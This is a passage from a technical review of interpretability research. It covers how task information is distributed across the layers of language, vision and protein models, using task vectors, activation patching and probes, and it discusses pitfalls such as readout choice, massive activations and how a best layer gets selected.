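Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms, capitals and translation into French. Each prompt had 20 examples, and they recorded the hidden state at the separator after the query. They built task vectors from 100 prompts per task and then measured, on 60 new prompts per task, how much of the hidden state lay in the task subspace:

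$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over all prompts, and $\hat h$ is the point in the task subspace closest to the hidden state $h$. The measure is close to 1 when $h$ lies almost entirely in the subspace, and near or slightly below 0 when the subspace explains none of the variation in $h$.

In every model, this share rose through the early layers, peaked at a normalised depth between 0.41 and 0.71, and then declined. The share at the peak was between 0.51 and 0.70. The location of the peak varied even among the five models with 32 layers, which peaked at layers 13, 13, 15, 16 and 18.

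The controls were odd versions of the tasks, such as spelling the answer backwards or writing the input word twice, and ordinary prose with no task. In 11 of the 12 models, both controls had very little in the task subspace at the peak layer. The exception was Google's Gemma-3-4B. It also peaked near the middle, and its value of 0.70 was the highest of all, but the odd tasks reached 0.41 at that layer and prose reached 0.38, because the model's hidden states share a large component whatever the input. After subtracting the prose value, Gemma-3-4B had the lowest peak of the 12.

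Yan and colleagues did not intervene in the pretrained models, so the mid-depth peak shows where the task takes up the largest share of the hidden state, but not necessarily where the model uses it. The share can fall in the last layers even if the task component stays the same size, because those layers add a different answer for each prompt.

A task can also be fully readable when its share is modest. At each model's peak layer, Yan and colleagues identified which of five tasks a prompt contained from its position relative to the task vectors. They did no better than chance after one example, but were right at least 97% of the time after four and always after 20. This was true even for Meta-Llama-3-8B, whose median accuracy on the 12 word tasks was only 8%. That accuracy may understate what the model can do, because it was measured only on the first token of each answer. If the figures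 are accurate, though, a model can represent which task it faces and still fail to perform it.

The concentration in the middle layers may also be specific to tasks like these. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 first-person statements by someone with a particular character, such as an interest in science, and then asked for another statement. The hidden state moved towards the vector for that character as the statements accumulated. The characters were easiest to tell apart at layer 6 of 32 in Llama and layer 1 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although layer 12 also gave good results in both models.

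Yan and colleagues point out that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a single attention layer can pool them. Naming capitals requires the model to first relate each country to its capital, which may take more layers. The comparison is rough because the experiment covered only three characters and chose its layers by a different criterion.

### Moving a step of reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran each of two models twice on 1,319 arithmetic word problems, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then patched the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

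| Layers patched | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| No patch, direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |

This evidence is causal, but it doesn't show that the hidden state identifies what kind of problem the model is solving, because both runs contain the same problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual hidden states carry information for solving the problem, concentrated in the middle and late layers. A patch could also work by making the model write out its reasoning when it was instructed not to. The two models solve 84.6% and 89.2% of the problems when they write out their reasoning.

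The late-layer results fit this second explanation better. Qwen's last layer had the highest success rate, at 35.3%. A hidden state inserted after the last layer can change only the next token, because no later layer processes it. The model then generates everything after that token by processing the text itself. In these cases changing one token was enough, and that token probably continues a sentence of reasoning.

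The differences between kinds of token support the same conclusion. Patching in states from verbs succeeded in 41.8% of attempts with Llama and 47.4% with Qwen, compared with 13.2% and 11.5% for states from numbers about to enter a calculation. Patches from verbs and names also led to worked-out reasoning more often, while patches from mathematical tokens tended to produce short answers.

Mehrafarin and colleagues checked that the content of the patch matters. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked. But a random vector is also unlikely to start a sensible sentence, so this control doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

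### Learned vectors in Idefics2

Researchers can also train a task vector directly. Ding, Shi and Zhang (*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, 2026) trained two vectors per task and added them to a prompt's token vectors before the first layer. They added a "readout" vector to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, and a "context" vector to most of the other tokens, including those of the image and the question.

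On the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, the learned vectors averaged 91.5% accuracy across five language models, compared with 75.8% for the original method of patching a hidden state. The comparison is uneven because the learned vectors were fitted to as many as 256 training queries per task, but it still shows that a task vector can work without being added in the middle of a network. When Ding and colleagues tested two image-and-text models, adding the vectors at the input was always best or tied for best, and the benefit shrank at later layers. The peak in an insertion profile therefore depends on the vector, because one taken from a middle layer suits the layers that follow it, while one trained for the input can act through all of them.

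To find where the context vector takes effect, Ding and colleagues gave Idefics2 yes/no questions about photographs. With the readout vector alone, the model answered "yes" to 45% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector cut this to 26%. They then let the context vector's changes reach the tokens after the image and question in only four consecutive layers at a time. Layers 12 to 15 alone recovered 94% of the gain in accuracy, layers 16 to 19 recovered 65%, and layers 20 to 31 recovered almost none.

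The first two figures add up to well over 100%, so these groups of layers can partly substitute for each other. Layers 12 to 15 are nearly sufficient for the gain, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them. They also seem to carry evidence from the photograph more than the identity of the task. The context vector increased the last token's attention to the image most in these layers.

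Layers 12 to 15 fall within the first half of Idefics2, where Luo and colleagues found that the last token still decodes to a colon. The two studies used different tasks, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that the last token can collect information that decides the answer several layers before the logit lens shows any sign of a task.

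## At which layers can probes read task information best?

The logit lens reveals a task only once the hidden state resembles a word such as "headquarters". Probes don't have this limitation, because researchers train a separate one on each layer. A probe profile plots each probe's accuracy on new inputs against depth.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a typical layer profile, measured with probes that identified which of ten emotions a text expressed. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked at layer 11 and declined towards the end. On new texts, the layer-11 probe was right 63.6% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, but a classifier that used only the words in each text, without the network, reached 54.6%. The hidden states therefore added nine percentage points. Layers 8 to 17 did about as well as layer 11, so the profile points to a broad region rather than one layer.

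### BERT and the centre of gravity

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim about the order in which information appears across a network's layers. The study probed the 24-layer version of BERT for eight language tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The probe received only the vectors for the words in question, such as a pronoun and a name, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

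Instead of training a separate probe on each layer, they gave one probe a weighted mixture of all the layers. Training set the weights $s_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1, together with the classifier. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

Layer 0 is the input vector for each token. If layers 0 to 3 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the centre of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

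They also trained a series of probes, each using one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains. If the score is 80 with layer 0 alone, 88 with layer 1 added, and 90 with layer 2 added, and later layers don't improve it, the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

Tenney and colleagues found that probes could identify parts of speech earliest in the network, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Traditional language software often processed these in the same order. The order held on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on a 12-layer BERT first labelled "toronto" as a city, and changed this to an organisation only after they had identified it as the thing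 being "smoked".

The two measures gave very different depths. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from simple cues. The centre of gravity is also ambiguous. It is 12 if all the weight is on layer 12, if layers 1 and 23 have half each, or if all 25 layers have equal weights. For two of the eight tasks, the weights were nearly equal across layers, so the centre of gravity doesn't identify a place in the network. Tenney and colleagues reported how uneven the weights were for each task, which helps readers spot such cases.

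*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the claim statistically. The centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.319 with the traditional order of the tasks, which could easily arise by chance with eight tasks (p = 0.44). The expected layer had a correlation of 0.933. But the order of the tasks also correlated strongly with how widely the gains were spread over the layers (0.869, ignoring the sign). A task with equal gains from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, which is higher than that of a task with most of its gains near the start. The apparent order could therefore come from semantic information being more spread out, even if it doesn't start any later. The largest gain came in the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight.

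Niu and colleagues also object that layer numbers should not be averaged because they are only a ranking. This objection seems weaker, since each layer is one processing step and an average at least counts steps. Their stronger objection is that the results depend on the random seed. They trained a probe to detect swapped neighbouring words and noted which layer had the most weight for each sentence. The standard deviation of this layer number was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another.

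They conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present in parallel throughout the layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also describes gradual change. Its mixing weights mostly changed smoothly with depth, even though the probe had no information about the order of the layers. BERT's profile may not apply even to closely related models. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that ELECTRA, which has a different training objective, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers.

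### Is compression the reason the middle does best?

Developers who need a vector that summarises a text usually take it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reranking. Their models included BERT, the next-word predictors Pythia and Llama 3, versions of Llama 3 adapted to attend in both directions, and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

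Skean and colleagues explain this by proposing that middle layers compress the input, discarding low-level detail but keeping information that is useful for many tasks, while the last layers can become too specialised in predicting words. To measure compression, they put the vectors for a prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which show how strongly the vectors extend in each of several independent directions. They then divide each eigenvalue by the total and calculate the entropy of these shares, using the same formula that Tang and colleagues applied to firing rates. Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, which indicates strong compression.

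In Pythia, this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. In the version with 410 million parameters, entropy and several related measures were strongly associated with task performance across layers. This is weak evidence that they affect performance, because any two curves that bend in the middle of the same network will be associated. Skean and colleagues report that middle layers did better in all the architectures, including BERT, whose entropy stayed high throughout. Strong compression is evidently not necessary for performance to peak in the middle layers.

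They also tested five image models. In four of them, accuracy kept rising up to the last layers. The exception was AIM, which had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. AIM predicts image patches one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training, called autoregressive, produces the pattern. BERT again doesn't fit this explanation, because it learns by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides.

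Other measurements show that autoregressive training doesn't always compress the middle layers most. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components (independent directions, ordered by variance) account for half the variance in a layer's hidden states. The table shows some of their results. All the models except BERT are autoregressive.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
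|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 123 | 100 | 88 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 184 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 216 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 373 | 240 | 35 |

Pythia and Qwen have an extreme bottleneck in their middle layers, while Llama 3.1 is most compressed in its last layers. The comparison with Skean and colleagues is imperfect because Li and Subramani compared words from many sentences rather than tokens within one prompt. A value of 1 could also come from a few tokens with extremely large activations, in which case the layer may not have discarded much information.

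*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) gives indirect evidence from a larger comparison, covering 25 text-embedding models and six ordinary language models on 30 tasks from the same benchmark. It describes each layer by its main directions of variation and measures how sharply the path of these directions bends from layer to layer. The bend was sharpest at a normalised depth of 0.56 in embedding models based on BERT-like networks, 0.89 in those based on autoregressive models, and 0.78 in the ordinary language models.

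The sharpest bend is near mid-depth in the BERT-like models, but not in the autoregressive models, where it should be near 0.5 if they reorganised information most in the middle. These results make the compression account less convincing. They don't rule it out, because a network can discard information without changing direction sharply, and Jiang and colleagues measured neither entropy nor accuracy at each layer. The advantage of middle layers on these text tasks is much better established than the reason for it.

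### Proteins, and the pull of the training objective

The last layers may do worse because they prepare the particular output the model is trained to produce. Protein language models provide a good test of this idea. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden amino acids or predict the next one, usually treating each as a token. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, trained probes on every layer of 13 such models for 15 tasks. Twelve tasks concerned the whole protein, such as its melting temperature or location in the cell. The other three concerned single amino acids, such as which kind of local fold each belongs to.

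With linear probes, the last layer was best in only 21% of the 186 combinations of model and task. That is still well above the roughly 3% we would expect if a network had 30 equally good layers and only random noise separated their scores.

The same problem affects a study of networks that encode molecules. *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five such networks on 22 tasks related to drug development and found that an earlier layer beat the last one in 81% of cases. The networks have 4, 5, 5, 12 and 15 layers, so an earlier layer would beat the last one in about 84% of cases through noise alone. Pinto also trained the networks further, up to each layer in turn, and the layers that had done well before this training tended to do well after it. This suggests that some of the differences between layers are probably real, although the 81% figure doesn't establish that.

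In the protein models, accuracy on whole-protein tasks rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% of the way through, and fell in the deepest layers. Accuracy on tasks about single amino acids rose steadily in most models. Joeres and colleagues explain this by the training objective, which also concerns single amino acids. Later layers help more when a task is closer to what the model learned to do.

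They then changed the objective by training ESM-2 150M further on each of six whole-protein tasks. Afterwards, probe accuracy on the new task generally rose all the way to the last layer, while the model became worse at predicting hidden amino acids. This is stronger evidence than the difference between the two kinds of task, because the curve changed even though the task stayed the same. The difference between the two kinds of task could also arise because probes for whole proteins read an average over all tokens.

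These results don't support the explanations based on compression or autoregressive training. Accuracy fell less in the last layers of three of the four autoregressive models than in the models that fill in hidden amino acids. Measures of compression did not predict which layer would be best. However, the training objective doesn't explain everything, and Joeres and colleagues cannot say why accuracy peaks at different layers for different whole-protein tasks.

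### Words, word forms and idioms

A language model's late layers might keep less information about the current word if they specialise in predicting the next one. Li and Subramani tested for this loss in 25 models and six languages. They trained one set of probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another to identify its inflection, such as the past tense. Linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy then declined, falling from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in most of the languages.

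The flat curve for inflection may partly be a ceiling effect. There are only a few inflections to choose from, compared with thousands of dictionary forms, and a probe that is nearly always right at the first layer has little room to improve. The flat curve also depends on the kind of probe. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached only 0.65 to 0.90 accuracy on inflection, and their accuracy fell with depth.

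Sentence type has a different layer profile from inflection. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) used Greek sentences whose type becomes clear only in a relative clause. Before the clause, probes were at chance in every layer, as expected. After it, their accuracy was above chance from the early layers onwards, peaked in the middle layers, and fell towards chance in the last layers, where Li and Subramani's linear probes could still read inflection.

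Two models can also have opposite layer profiles on the same task. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate idioms such as "bite the bullet" from ordinary sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 0.975 in layers 12 to 16 of 16. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at 0.85 at the input and fell to about chance by the end of the network.

The experiment used only 40 sentences, so the two peaks correspond to 39 and 34 correct answers. The probes' success at the input also suggests that the two groups of sentences simply use different words. The probes received only the 15 entries of each hidden state that contributed most to its overall variation. If information about idioms moved to other entries, accuracy would fall even though the layer still contained that information.

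### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label check to measure how much a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, and that word kept the same tag in every sentence. "Run" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

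Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model with two main layers. The table compares a linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it was much better at memorising. The peak layer also depended on the measure, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 but clearly more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, so a probe there can do well by memorising each word's usual tag. Early peaks in other probe profiles could have the same cause.

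*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to subtracting the control score, because random tags make a poor comparison with real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is just to memorise each word's tag.

Li and Subramani's results show how selectivity can mislead. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for dictionary forms. They conclude that models memorise the connection between a word and its dictionary form. But the dictionary form depends almost entirely on the word, since "walked" nearly always belongs to "walk". This makes the real task very similar to the control, so selectivity would be near zero even if a layer identified every word perfectly. A selectivity profile would therefore hide the early peak in the accuracy curve.

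A control works better when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on the patching experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues by using probes to predict which hidden states from the reasoning will produce the right answer. Early states do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

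Another useful check is to test the same probe on a different kind of text, especially for emotions, which a probe can often predict from vocabulary alone. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), some texts contained emotion words and others conveyed the emotion only through the situation. In every model, probes trained on texts without emotion words worked better on texts with them than the reverse. So an emotion profile based only on texts full of emotion words may mainly show where the network represents those words.

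None of these checks changes what the network does, so a network may never use information that passes them all.

### Moving a probe to another layer

Each layer has its own probe, so a profile can be flat even if the network represents something differently from layer to layer. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, examined how eight language models represent jealousy and concluded that the representations become stable in the middle-to-late layers. Researchers can test this kind of stability directly by training a probe on one layer and applying it to another without retraining.

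*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's preferences as numbers, then tested each layer's probe on every other layer. Probes from early layers did poorly on late layers, and vice versa. Among layers from about 26 onwards, a probe trained on one layer worked well on the others. The directions learned by probes at layers 2 to 17 were also nearly at right angles to those learned at layers 29 to 59.

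Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so an early probe should keep working at later layers unless they cancel the vector it detects or add unrelated variation in the same direction. A uniform change in the size of the hidden states wouldn't explain the probe's failure, because the study measured correlations, which don't depend on scale. The later layers must have changed how the preference was encoded or made the early form hard to detect.

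An accurate early probe may identify a direction that the last layers don't use. The early information could still matter, because a layer in between may have read it and written it back in another form.

The best layer can also depend on whether a probe has to work in more than one language. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how difficult a question was. Probes on shallow layers transferred best to other languages, but accuracy within one language kept improving in deeper layers.

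*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained to separate true from false statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost every true statement as false and almost every false one as true. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement. The early probes would make these errors if they detected whether the things in a sentence belong together, such as Paris and France, and ignored "not". If the probes had been tested only on the original statements, layer 4 would have looked as good as any later layer for reading truth.

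## How does the choice of tokens and averages move the peak?

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 in layer A and 3, 3, 3 and 3 in layer B. A profile that takes the maximum in each layer peaks at A, which has a strong signal at one token (8 against 3). A profile of averages peaks at B, which has a weak signal at every token (3 against 2). So does a profile of sums (12 against 8) or of the last token alone (3 against 0). Sums and averages agree here because both layers have four tokens. In MAE-VQGAN the encoder and decoder have different numbers of tokens, so sums and averages can disagree.

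Researchers can also average the token vectors before scoring anything and train a probe on the result. This can hide information. If an entry is 2 at one token and −2 at another, it averages to 0, so a probe on the average can't use it, although a probe on either token could.

### Four ways to read a layer

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the readout matters across 25 text models and 13 datasets. The tasks were classifying single texts (by topic or emotion, for example), classifying sentence pairs, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions.

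They turned each layer into a single vector in up to four ways: using the classification token, which BERT-style models add to the start of every input to summarise it; using the last token; averaging all tokens; and, for some two-sentence tasks, combining the averages of the two sentences. They then trained probes on every layer, which gave 617 layer profiles, each averaged over three random seeds. The table shows which third of the network contained the best layer.

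| What the probe reads | Profiles | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Classification token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Two sentences combined | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

Batra and colleagues suggest that averaging exposes evidence already in the individual tokens, while the classification token depends on later layers to gather it. This fits how a transformer works, because the classification token starts with the same vector in every text. A probe on it can do no better than chance until attention heads have brought in information from the other tokens. The average depends on the text's words from the start, and words such as "striker" or "shares" already help to identify the topic of a news story.

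The first two rows of the table can't be compared fairly, because Batra and colleagues used averaging only to classify single texts but used the classification token for all four kinds of task. In their counts for single-text classification alone, the peak was in the first third in 61% of profiles with averaging, but only 23% (33 of 143) with the classification token or the last token. The readout therefore affects where the peak falls even when the kind of task stays the same.

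Averaging also explains part of the apparent effect of the task. Overall, 42% of the profiles for single texts peaked early, compared with 13% for sentence pairs. Excluding the averaged profiles lowers the figure for single texts to 23%.

Switching between averaging and the last token can move the peak almost from one end of a network to the other. Contrastive sentence models have had extra training to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For one group of them, the median peak on single-text classification was at a normalised depth of 0.08 with averaging and 0.83 with the last token (layers 1 and 10 in a 12-layer network). Each median comes from only 12 profiles, apparently from two models, and a third of the last-token profiles still peaked early.

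A late peak can also come from a poor readout. Batra and colleagues compared readouts on the same model, dataset and probe, using the best layer for each. On single texts, averaging over tokens beat the classification token in 96% of 107 comparisons, by a mean of 8.3 percentage points. It beat the last token in all 36 comparisons, by a mean of 29 points. The classification token's late peaks thus show the layer at which information reaches that token, although other tokens held more of it throughout the network.

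These results may not apply to today's large language models. The 25 models have 66 million to 581 million parameters, and most are encoders like BERT, in which every token can attend to the whole text. Batra and colleagues tested the four decoder-only models, which predict the next word as GPT and Llama do, on multiple-choice questions only.

### Near-ties

On multiple-choice questions, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 30 profiles, the middle third in 31 and the last third in 29. Batra and colleagues suggest that this spread reflects how models score answers. But the same spread would also be expected if all layers were about equally good and random noise decided which scored highest.

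The study also recorded the earliest layer within 0.01 of the best score, to find profiles where a much earlier layer does almost as well as the peak. With averaging on single texts, models trained like BERT to fill in hidden words had their best layer in the first third of the network in 54% of profiles, and a layer within 0.01 of the best in that third in 88%. For one model on multiple-choice questions, the median peak was at a depth of 0.83, but the first third always contained a layer that did almost as well. Reporting only the peak would suggest that the information is concentrated near the end of this network, even though its profile is nearly flat.

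A difference of 0.01 in accuracy between layers is often too small to measure reliably. If a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 test texts, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.013. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise, because the probes are tested on the same texts and make many of the same errors. Still, it makes sense to report the range of layers that do about as well as the best one, and to check whether that range stays the same on new texts.

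A profile can also be flat because the token being read holds little task information at any layer. For one readout in the decoder-only models, a layer in the first third of the network scored within 0.01 of the best layer in all 24 profiles. Batra and colleagues present this as a useful region that forms early. Their tables label the readout as the classification token, but these models don't have one, so it was probably the first token of the text. The first token in a decoder can't attend to anything after it, so its hidden state would contain almost nothing about the question at any depth. Consistent with this, the last token did better in 23 of 24 comparisons.

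### Hidden states and logits

Researchers can also read either the hidden state or the logits it produces. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared the two in three models that process images and text. They asked each model whether a picture contained an object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained probes at the position where the model answers to recover other facts, including the object's size and material and how much noise they had added to the picture.

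The best layer for hidden states was consistently an intermediate one, while the best layer for logits was the last. Logits from earlier layers, obtained with the tuned lens, were almost always much less informative than those from the final layer.

The intermediate peak for hidden states is also slight, because the last layer was usually about as good as the best one. The difference in the logits is clearer, probably because the network prepares its hidden states for output mainly in its later layers.

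The number of logits also matters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes identified the object's colour with 85% accuracy from the best hidden state, but only 14% from the two highest logits, compared with 12% for guessing. With a few dozen logits, accuracy rose to 84%.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a similar contrast in decoder-only language models. On the same school science questions, linear probes did best at a normalised depth between 0.25 and 0.75. With the logit lens, the accuracy of the larger models stayed nearly flat until a depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, then rose sharply. Like Skean and colleagues, they attribute the middle peak to compression, and they propose that the last layers then refine the result to predict words. But the logit lens favours late layers because it applies the final output step to every layer. The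 two curves could therefore differ even if the middle layers compressed nothing.

### A few enormous activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with scores based on the size of activations. In one hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2, but the largest was 2,622. At most four activations were this extreme, and they were always in the same two entries of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

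A few values like these can determine a whole profile. A typical token's hidden state in this model would have a length of roughly 20. If nine tokens have that length and the first token has a length of 2,622, the average is about 280, and the first token contributes 94% of it. The massive activations appear in layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. A profile of average lengths would therefore jump at layer 2, stay high through most of the network and drop near the end, whatever the task.

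Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on these activations. Setting them to zero in layer 2 reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values made no difference. The model evidently uses them as constants, so they can be essential without carrying information about a particular input.

They can also distort the variance-ratio score if researchers apply it to hidden states. Across 100 texts, the two largest activations had standard deviations of 141 and 83, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary entries. Their variances add up to about 27,000, while those of the other 4,094 entries add up to about 1,000. At a token with these activations, about 96% of the score's numerator and denominator would come from two entries, so any task difference in the others would barely change the score.

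Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early parts of the network add these massive values to the hidden state, and a few late parts cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, layer 7 adds them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer. The distance that a layer moves the hidden state would spike at exactly these layers, so it is no safer as a score than the hidden state's length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that a different way of rescaling activations inside the model suppressed the massive values without making the model worse at predicting text.

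A single very long token vector can also distort measures of compression. If ten token vectors are at right angles to one another, nine of length 1 and one of length 100, the entropy that Skean and colleagues used to measure compression is about 0.01, compared with 2.30 if all ten have length 1. The other nine vectors are the same in both cases, so the network has discarded nothing about those tokens.

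Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector must lower the entropy in this way, and tested this in LLaMA3 8B. When they removed what the first feed-forward part adds at the first token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the massive activations as a way the model compresses information. But the experiment shows that one token causes most of the dip, so the dip is weak evidence that the middle layers compress the rest of the text.

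### Removing the outliers

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token. In a decoder this loses little information, because the first token can't contain information about the text that follows. But it often isn't enough. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". In some image models, they appeared at different patches in different pictures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model combines two kinds of attention, the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next, so a fixed list of tokens to exclude could miss some.

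Taking the median over tokens avoids the need for a list, but it can also remove the signal. In the example with layers A and B, the median for layer A is 0 because its only high score affects the median no more than an outlier would. If a model gathers task information at the last token, a median over the whole prompt would hide it. It is safer to choose a token for a reason, such as its role in producing the answer, and then check that position for massive activations.

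Another correction is to standardise each entry by subtracting its average over many texts and dividing by its standard deviation. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends this when measuring similarity between hidden states. It found that only one to five entries determined most of the variation in similarity, and that removing a single entry often completely changed which pairs of tokens looked alike. Standardising can amplify noise, because it gives entries that barely vary the same weight as the rest.

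### Hidden states that grow with depth

Even without outliers, hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this a well-known property of models that rescale the hidden state before each layer reads it, as most current language models do. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length grows whenever a layer's addition points partly in the same direction as the existing hidden state. If each of 16 layers added a vector of length 1, the sum would have length 16 if the vectors all pointed in the same direction, but only 4 if they were all at right angles to each other.

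Suppose the length of the hidden states grows by 4.5% per layer. After 48 layers, they would be about eight times as long. If the angle between the hidden states for two tasks stayed the same, the distance between them would also grow about eightfold, and a profile of distances would peak at the last layer even though the tasks had become no easier to tell apart.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that layers rescale their input, so what they compute depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its length. Researchers therefore often divide by the length or compare angles. For example, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures what each layer adds relative to the length of the hidden state, although this makes additions of equal size look smaller in deeper layers.

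The variance-ratio score and the t-statistic don't need this correction because they stay the same if every entry in a layer doubles. Probe scores can change, because training usually penalises large weights and hidden states with larger norms need smaller weights to produce the same output. The growth in norm can therefore make a late layer seem slightly easier to read. Fedzechkina and colleagues avoided this by standardising every input to their probes.

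Growth also differs between tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average length of ordinary tokens starts to rise at a normalised depth of about 0.4 to 0.6 and rises sharply near the end, while the first token's length levels off or falls. An average over all tokens combines these two changes, so it describes neither well.

### Choosing a layer

With labelled data, the usual method is to train a probe on every layer and pick the one with the best score. That best score is too high on average, because a layer is more likely to be picked when chance errors raise its score. If 28 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors above the true value. Testing all the layers on the same texts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

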